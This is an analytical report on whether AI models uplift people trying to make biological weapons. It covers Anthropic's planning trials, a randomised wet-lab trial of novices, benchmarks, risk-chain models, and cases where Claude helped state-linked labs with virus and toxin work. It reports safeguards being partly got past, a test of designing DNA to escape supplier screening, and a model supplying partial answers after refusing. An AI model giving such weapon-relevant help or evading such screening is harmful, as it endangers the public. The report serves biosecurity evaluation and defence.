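Writing a plan is harder than taking an exam because the parts must fit together. In trials that Anthropic described in September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, got much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical errors.

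Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but RAND's teams used chatbots that could refuse their questions, so comparing the two results does not show how much difference two years of progress made. Such company trials have also been very small, with Zhang and colleagues mentioning samples of eight to ten people.

In 2026 Anthropic gave a harder test to biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols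 were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

Ten people in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. It would be odd if Opus 4.6 were less useful, so the participants and conditions probably account for some of the differences in scores. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

Even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. A pass-or-fail score would therefore show no improvement from one model to the next, although the number of errors an expert would need to correct fell considerably. Counting errors can give an earlier warning, but it reveals little about what a novice could do with no expert to consult. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. It also stressed that even experts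 would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

In a second, more open-ended planning trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to devise a scenario with catastrophic potential. The graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and had also benefited greatly from the model. In several cases the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Experts, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic describes the model as multiplying abilities that people already have.

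More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model themselves and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might seem that way because people overlook errors outside their own field, which would be a bigger problem for a novice.

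By June 2026 Anthropic was saying that its newer Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, objects that the evaluations involving people may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. With so few people, the verdict could depend as much on which experts were chosen as on the model.

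### Design work on a computer

Some newer benchmarks test a model as an agent that does the computer work itself, using software tools over many steps. One from SecureBio covers designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert on it, as other leading models had done. On two long virology tasks scored out of 1, Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, while Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91, so the newer model passed the threshold on the first task with a gain of only 0.02.

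Results on DNA design were more mixed. In one test, a model had to design fragments that would fit together correctly and also escape a supplier's safety screening. Mythos Preview could meet either requirement but could not reliably meet both at once. Scoring each step separately can therefore mislead, because an attacker would need a single design that met every requirement.

The model did better on a legitimate design problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies. It had to use a small set of measurements to learn how RNA sequences affect a biological function, predict how other sequences would perform and design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match the best of them at both prediction and design. The data were unpublished,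 so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

RAND notes that agents may also make specialised design tools usable by non-experts. SecureBio uses a set of protein-design tasks to test how well models operate such tools, but GPT-5.5 refused so many of them that the results are a poor measure of its ability.

### Why scores can be too high or too low

Leaked answers can make scores too high, because a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training and people can look them up. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions. Novices with models clearly beat the best model working alone only on this benchmark (28 percent against 21 percent), so that result needs particular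 caution.

Rubrics can give model-assisted answers higher scores for reasons unrelated to danger. OpenAI awarded points for completeness, and answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and contain more relevant details. OpenAI pointed out that people using the internet may find a detail, recognise its importance and still not write it down. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models made answers about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. A marker who counts details would reward the extra length, even if the instructions were harder to follow.

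Giving partial credit for each correct step overstates the value of a plan if an early mistake makes all the later steps useless. OpenAI's graders therefore gave no credit for advanced steps in a category when someone had missed a preliminary one. Automated graders would make large tests cheaper, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) caution in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their own grader's accuracy needs a more rigorous check. They also found it difficult to write rubrics that deal properly with the order of steps.

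Refusals can make a score too low or too high. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the other ten correctly. Its score is 8 percent if refusals count as wrong answers and 80 percent if the tester leaves them out. The first figure may understate what the model knows, and the second depends on ten questions that may be easier than the rest. In a real case, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions on SecureBio's test about human pathogens.

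Even counting refusals is hard. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. That figure comes mostly from what participants wrote in their own words, and someone who doesn't mention a problem may still have had one. The virology test leaves out openly hazardous material, so many of its questions may also have been unlikely to trigger refusals.

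Trials with people can understate the risk if the participants use the models badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone got 49 percent on a molecular biology test, while novices who could consult models got 25 percent. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the figures were 61 and 42 percent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. People may learn to use models more effectively, or agents may do more of the work for them, so a trial from 2025 could underestimate what the same models would contribute later.

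Deferring to the model works well on an exam the model can pass, but poorly when the user's idea is wrong and the model accepts it, as happened in Anthropic's planning trial. A novice would need to know which situation they were in.

Written tests don't measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. *BioTIER* describes an important gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and ability in a real laboratory, so written test scores may overstate the risk if the need for tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. But they may also understate it, because participants in a written trial can't use the model to correct a flawed protocol after a failed attempt. Wet-lab trials can test whether novices are able to do this.

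## Do models help novices do the laboratory work?

Before 2026, very few researchers had studied beginners using AI models in a physical laboratory. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had ten participants, and one from Anthropic had eight. Pilots this small can detect only extreme effects. If eight people were split evenly, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which is commonly used for small samples, would find a significant difference only if all four people with a model succeeded and all four without one failed. If ten people were split evenly and nobody without a model succeeded, at least four of the five people with one would have to succeed.

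The first large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Those with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. This is the best evidence so far on whether models help novices with physical work, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so it doesn't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

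### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and about half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology.

The team randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous content. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but the team blocked AI tools on that group's computers, including AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for technical help.

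Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the team assigned the groups. They then had 39 laboratory sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

The second, third and fourth tasks made up the core sequence, which imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The tasks used unrelated materials, so no participant carried a single project from start to finish.

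Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples under coded names and mixed them, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used AI.

The team had registered its main measure of success before the trial began. It later cut the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth, because it had given them too little material to make the original amount. It did this before learning which group had done better, so it could not have chosen the new target to favour either result.

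### The results

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table shows the success rates for each task. The rates include everyone the team assigned to a group, even the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
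| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The evidence that AI helped was clearest for growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the other group, a larger and statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

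That result could be due to chance, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models made no difference, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time. But the AI group also worked faster and needed fewer attempts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

More than half of the internet group kept the cells growing, which surprised the researchers. They had expected this task to be hard because students usually learn it from a mentor. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit knowledge. Many novices apparently learned enough from videos and repeated practice, which supports SecureBio's view that people can learn basic techniques within weeks. Far fewer people could assemble DNA or produce the virus.

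The trial also gives limited evidence on whether the steps in the risk chain are independent. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If these successes were unrelated, one or two people would be expected to do both, but at least five did. People who succeeded at one task were therefore more likely to succeed at the other, as in the earlier example of competent and incompetent attackers.

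### What nine completions can show

The internet group had five completions. On the test the team used, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. That is 17 percent of the group, or about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Twelve completions would have given a p-value of about 0.064, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

If models doubled a novice's chance of completing the sequence, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the AI group would have had about ten completions on average, and the trial would usually have found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

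The trial had such low statistical power because novices did much worse than the team expected. The team had planned for success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models of 2025 doubled novices' success rate, or that they made novices considerably worse at the work.

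The trial does rule out some large effects. Before the results were known, biology experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the sequence. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer completions would have been about one in a million. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is also well outside the confidence interval, which runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

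However, the forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still inside the interval. So their clearest mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed at all. The trial does not prove that models don't help, nor do exam scores prove that a model can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months.

### Signs of help along the way

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and about an 86 percent probability that AI helps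 at all.

The researchers designed this analysis after the trial, in response to the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. It also uses results from tasks that many people passed, such as measuring liquids, to estimate how much models help with tasks that few people passed. That is reasonable if models help about equally with both, but the results for growing cells and assembling DNA suggest that they may not.

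In the same statistical model that gives 1.42, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Treating 1.42 as the gain at each of three stages and multiplying would give a much higher figure, nearly threefold.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent.

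The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task must already have passed the first four, so a small early lead would carry through to the later steps. Much of the lead arose because more people in the AI group began each task, chose some materials and attempted the procedure.

The trial ended after eight weeks, too early to show whether the people who had got further would go on to finish the work. They might have succeeded with another two months, in which case the trial missed some of the model's benefit. Or they might have been stuck at a step that the model cannot help with, in which case their extra progress would be of little use to an attacker, who needs a finished product.

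### How the participants used the models

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show tacit skills, such as how to hold an instrument or recognise healthy cells.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. This matters to anyone who relies on users' impressions of a chatbot, because the people with the most experience of using one for this work grew more sceptical.

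Heavier use did not clearly lead to better results either. People who exchanged more text with the models were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suspect that some participants did not know how to use the models effectively, despite their training.

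The models did worst at helping participants assemble DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND compared the conversations of the trial's AI group with its laboratory notebooks to find out why people had failed at this task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

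Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the results by what each person had used in their last attempt, because the original analysis had counted what people requested. In the AI group, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most people chose correctly and then failed at the lab work. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and the notebooks showed that they often used them.

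| Point reached in assembling DNA | People in the AI group | Lost since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces or the wrong method, a problem they could have solved on a computer. Only 17 had made workable choices and then failed in the laboratory. Of the 29 people who had a real chance, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent. The original count implied a success rate of 21 percent for the hands-on work.

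At least for this task, many novices failed because they followed a wrong plan, which a better model might have corrected. This weakens one common reading of the trial, that novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

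By a rough calculation, better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the task. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been a statistically significant lead over the 14 who completed it in the internet group.

The calculation is optimistic because the people who made the right choices were probably more capable or more careful than the rest. Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench even with perfect advice, which Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge by saying that the success rate "could be as high as 41%". Perfect advice could have added anywhere from none to all of those 13 extra completions.

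Old transcripts have other limits as evidence about newer models. Researchers can put a participant's question to a 2026 model and check the answer, but they can't know whether the participant would have understood it or followed it, or what they would have asked next. If a correct answer had got the participant past one obstacle, the transcript doesn't show how they would have handled the next, because they never reached it.

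Rodriguez and colleagues looked at choosing DNA because it was a computing problem with a checkable answer, and they expected models to be useful for it. An improvement on that task is weak evidence that models help people produce the virus, which only 14 people in the AI group managed to do. SecureBio had also argued a few weeks earlier that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people believe, so it would be useful for researchers with no such position to repeat the analysis.

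### Can newer models interpret an experiment?

To help a novice whose experiment has failed, a model must interpret messy results and suggest what to do next. Several new benchmarks test these abilities directly. None involves novices, but they give some idea of whether the models of late 2026 could help more than the models used in the trial.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, built the tasks from real experiments. The data include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. The model has to notice errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

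GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, earned 66.7 percent of the available marks, up from 43.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures reported by DeepTech. But OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory, and gives examples of its errors. In one task, Astra correctly saw two different patterns in the results but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, giving a total about 12 percent too high.

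An experienced scientist could catch either mistake by checking the picture again, but a novice might not know to check. In these tasks, the model also receives data that someone has already collected and selected, whereas a beginner has to work out which photograph to take and which detail to mention.

Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is separate from the older LAB-Bench, gave models 20 sets of real laboratory records. Each set stopped where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The models had to make that decision, and the researchers marked each answer on 20 to 22 points drawn from the laboratory's actual decision.

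GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, each earning about 41 percent of the points. Reilly and colleagues found that the models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. After a one-sentence hint, the models often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. That knowledge is much less useful to a novice than to a trained biologist, who may be able to supply the hint.

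The test is small, and each model tried each task only once. The marking also treats the laboratory's decision as correct, so a model could lose points for proposing a different experiment that would have worked just as well. The scores are evidence that models still plan differently from experienced scientists, but they are weaker evidence of how often the models' advice would fail.

DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a project in which an international team connected seven models to automated laboratories and let them direct 4,079 real experiments. A model proposed a recipe, machines rather than people carried it out, and the model received the measurements. The experiments used simple, cheap chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a colour, so they provide little evidence about work with living organisms.

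Even this was difficult for the models. In most of the tasks that involved finding a recipe, they had only 12 attempts. On the hardest of these tasks, none of 54 runs reached the target. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 points for this kind of work in a computer simulation and 16 on physical equipment. Machines did all the handling, so poor manual skill cannot explain the gap. Measurement errors and unreliable equipment also make laboratory work difficult, and a model has to deal with them whether a person or a robot carries out its instructions.

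The team also made some of the equipment dispense slightly wrong amounts partway through. The models recovered in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect. In one of these runs, a Claude model repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept using measurements from before the change and recovered only in the last round.

Models can do much better when they have many more attempts. DeepTech also reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins. Over six rounds, the system cut the cost of production to about 40 percent below the previous best. A novice working alone would be much closer to the 12 attempts than to the 36,000. Access to a large automated laboratory would change that, but its owner would have a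 chance to see what the customer was making.

### The missing trial with 2026 models

No published trial seems to have given novices 2026 models in a physical laboratory. The Active Site result is for models that are more than a year old, and the newer evidence doesn't involve novices. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND and the rise in benchmark scores both suggest that a new trial would find more uplift. Nobody can say how much, and experts' most recent predictions of such a result were wrong about both groups.

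Four new leading models appeared during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone, according to a post by Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Righetti also writes that preparing and running the trial took a team of four more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

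Money is a smaller obstacle to running more trials than one might expect. This trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated $400,000 for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add little. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such studies. He proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model still predict results in the laboratory.

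He considers the 2025 result informative because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a matter of opinion. If a future trial found a gain of 15 percentage points, the result would now be much easier to interpret, because researchers would know that the gain more than tripled the rate at which novices succeed on their own.

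Righetti also warns that a laboratory trial, like a written one, may understate what a model can do for a determined user. The Active Site participants could work only during their sessions and were not allowed to study at home, while an attacker could take as long as they needed.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided safety officers, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. It also simplified some of the tasks, especially assembling DNA. Participants did not have to obtain anything, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or connect the separate tasks into one project. Both groups had these advantages, so they affect the absolute success rate more directly than the comparison between the groups. A model might help more or less with the stages the trial left out, but nobody has measured this.

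The proposal for a trial every six months depends on developers being able to act on a bad result. If a trial shows that a model already on sale gives novices serious help, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This approach does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies people already have.

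## Are novices, trained biologists or states the greater concern?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies about people with only basic technical backgrounds, and the largest laboratory trial recruited novices. Trained biologists can already do much of the work that a novice would need help with, and a government can employ thousands of them. The greatest concern depends on how many people in each group would try to make a biological weapon, how often they would succeed and how much a model would help them.

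### The argument from numbers

Almost everyone is a novice. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology. Suppose also that one person in a million in either group would commit mass murder if they had the means. The country has about 300 dangerous novices and an expected 0.2 dangerous biologists. For the two groups to pose the same total risk, a dangerous biologist would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice.

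The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. Of the novices who had only the internet, 6.6 percent completed the core tasks, so an expert who never failed would succeed about 15 times as often. If laboratory work of that kind were the only hard part of an attack, novices would be by far the larger danger. But if an attack involved three separate obstacles that each favoured experts that much, an expert would be more than 3,000 times as likely to succeed, and biologists would be the larger danger. Nobody has measured how many such obstacles there are.

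In CTC at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy lists three barriers to biological weapons: an inherited cultural prohibition, a "moat" that faces beginners, and the tacit knowledge needed to cross it. Trained biologists have already overcome the last two, so the prohibition, their own values and the risk of being caught are most of what holds them back. These restraints have worked well among biologists. The case for watching novices is that a capable enough model would leave only the same restraints on a much larger and less carefully selected group.

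### Why trained people may matter first

Trained biologists are better able than novices to catch a model's errors, and they have the manual skill to act on a right answer. In Anthropic's planning trials, the model mostly multiplied abilities that people already had. This suggests that each improvement in models helps trained people before it helps novices. If a developer waited for novices to succeed in a laboratory trial before tightening its safeguards, its models might already have been helping more skilled people for a year or more.

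This argument is about timing and doesn't show that trained people pose the larger total risk. Trained people are few, and many need little help. Those with the most to gain may be people between novices and specialists, such as someone with a biology degree who has never worked in the relevant field. They outnumber specialists, and a model might only have to fill one or two gaps in their knowledge. Good advice on what had gone wrong would probably have been more useful to the virologist who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme than to a complete beginner.

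Past attacks give only limited support for the focus on trained people. Bruce Ivins and the leaders of Aum's programme all had scientific training, but while biological weapons required training, only trained people could get far enough to be noticed. The record is also incomplete. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped or how many people gave up because the work was too hard, according to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a New York Times analysis.

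A laboratory trial with trained biologists would help, but nobody seems to have published one, either by May 2026 or since. Such a trial is harder to design than one with novices, who all have almost no experience. One expert may have three years of laboratory experience and another twenty, so chance differences between two small groups could hide the effect of a model.

A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each biologist would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half of them would start with the model. The researchers would then compare each person's two results. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second.

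### Numbers against skill in the risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson built their risk-chain model to find out whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater danger. By power they mean an actor's resources and ability. They assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as power rises, following a power law. They also assumed that an actor's chance of passing any one stage follows an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for weak actors, rises quickly in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

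If n actors in a group each have a chance s of passing each of N independent stages, the expected number of successes from that group is:

n × s^N

Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack occurred, the attacker would probably be a powerful one, even though weak actors are far more numerous. An attacker must succeed at every necessary stage, and greater skill improves the odds at each one, while a larger number of actors multiplies the overall risk only once. As the number of necessary stages falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

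As an invented example, suppose 10,000 novices each attempt an attack with a 10 percent chance of success at each stage, 100 trained biologists with a 50 percent chance, and one state programme with a 95 percent chance. The table gives each group's share of the expected successes.

| Stages in the chain | Novices | Trained biologists | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 14% | 86% |
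| 5 | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1% |

With these numbers, the most likely attacker is the novices if an attack has one or two stages, the biologists if it has three to seven, and the state if it has eight or more. A model that made several stages almost certain to succeed for everyone would in effect reduce the number of stages, and could change the most likely attacker from states to biologists or from biologists to novices.

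A model might instead give everyone a little help at every stage. Suppose it raises the novices' chance of success at each of ten stages from 10 to 20 percent, and the biologists' from 50 to 60 percent. Each novice becomes about 1,000 times as likely to complete all ten stages, and each biologist about six times as likely. But the novices' initial chance of completing them all was almost zero, so the biologists still account for about 500 times as many of the extra expected successes. With only two stages, however, the same help adds 300 expected successes among the novices and 11 among the biologists. A large relative uplift for novices in a trial would therefore not show that they had become the main danger.

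The example assumes how many actors try, which is the least certain number of all. The Soviet Union completed the technical stages but never used its weapons operationally, so a very capable state may still contribute little to the risk of a deliberate attack. The groups also overlap. Ivins was a trained biologist acting alone, but he had the skills and access of a government laboratory. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists insiders like him among the threats that weaken physical barriers to misuse.

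### If one stage is far harder than the rest

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes much further than Sandberg and Nelson's finding that the hardest stage is the main limit on attackers. He argues that, for a weapon with global consequences, one stage is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it. Success at that stage depends on how a new organism behaves in the outside world, which he says nobody could calculate from its design, even with a superintelligent AI. He thinks only a well-resourced programme that set out to cause harm could pass that stage, so governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting large numbers of biologists.

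Montague presents his paper as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. He describes them as finding that weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract reports this only for chains with few stages. The two papers are closer than he suggests and differ mainly on how hard the hardest stage is.

He says his model substitutes for missing data, so his figures for the difficulty are theoretical estimates. The argument also covers only weapons that are new and could spread around the world. He thinks society could probably contain a known disease, because doctors would recognise it and might already have vaccines and treatments. Even if he is right, a known agent could kill hundreds or thousands of people before it was contained, and many company policies and studies cover attacks of that size.

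On the evidence so far, people with some training are the more immediate concern for known threats. Few novices in the Active Site trial completed even a simplified part of the laboratory work, which suggests that the full process still has many stages or at least one very hard one. Either would favour people who already have some of the skills. That judgement could change quickly if models or laboratory automation made several stages easy for everyone.

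### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are another reason to focus less on novices. They matter mainly for novel threats, and they produce a sequence or structure on a computer. Someone still has to choose a sensible problem, judge the output, make what the tool designed and test whether it works. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, use the usual shorthand that chatbots "raise the floor" and design tools "raise the ceiling".

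Experts still disagree about how dangerous a weapon AI could help someone make. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies found that AI tools could design fairly simple biological structures, such as toxins and other individual molecules. The tools could not design an entirely new virus, and the data needed to train them to do so did not exist. Even a good design would have to be physically made and tested.

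A later experiment by scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, showed that AI could design a complete, working virus under favourable conditions. They used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from a huge range of species, and, according to Enikos, trained it further on a closely related group of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The model generated hundreds of thousands of new genomes, and 16 of them led to working viruses that had never existed in nature. Scientists can't tell from these 16 how often the designs work, because they can make and test only a small selection of what such a model generates.

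The result weakens the claim that AI cannot design a whole virus, but it is still some way from designing a weapon. The scientists had many examples of closely related viruses to train on, and they could test the designs safely on bacteria. They were also experts working in one of the world's best-equipped settings. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and related species out of its training data. A novice with the same software would have had no obvious way to turn its output into a working virus.

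According to Enikos, Endy told the New York Times that general models such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, but that models built for biology could change this. The Belfer Center also considers AI-assisted design the long-term threat with the gravest consequences. But it considers lower barriers for novices the most immediate risk, and thinks physical obstacles are already weakening. Endy's view fits the laboratory evidence better, although that evidence comes from 2025 models.

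AI agents blur the distinction between helping novices and extending what experts can do. According to Righetti and colleagues, they make design tools easier for novices to use and let experts explore many more designs. Agents could also help people build new tools. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, in only four months. With an agent doing much of the programming, a smaller or less skilled team might manage something similar.

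But data may be a bigger obstacle than programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, the previous version, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The collection of protein structures it learned from took decades to assemble and cost about $12 billion, but it is public, so later developers did not have to pay for it again. Where nobody has gathered the necessary data, a better programming agent would not help much, and a state that could run its own experiments would have a large advantage over an individual. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a major obstacle but are quite uncertain, partly because a model trained on little data might still be dangerous at one narrow task.

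### Scientists who used Claude

Until 2026, the public debate about who might misuse a model had almost no evidence from actual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

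| What the scientists wanted help with | Apparent setting | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research to enhance a virus | Military research institute | Blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped edit research papers |
| Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Credible research institution | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
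| A grant application for research on weakening a virus | State-associated laboratory | Did not block it |
| Designing molecules based on venoms | State-supported programme | Largely did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | National research programme | Largely did not block it |

Claude's contribution varied widely. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical, because the models involved could not do expert-level biology. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That could save a trained scientist a lot of time, but it doesn't show that Claude enabled research the laboratory could not otherwise have done.

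The safeguards let most of the toxin work through by design. Anthropic had built its classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophe. It mostly did not cover skilled users with ambiguous projects, such as these specialists, who were working on new compounds that might become medicines.

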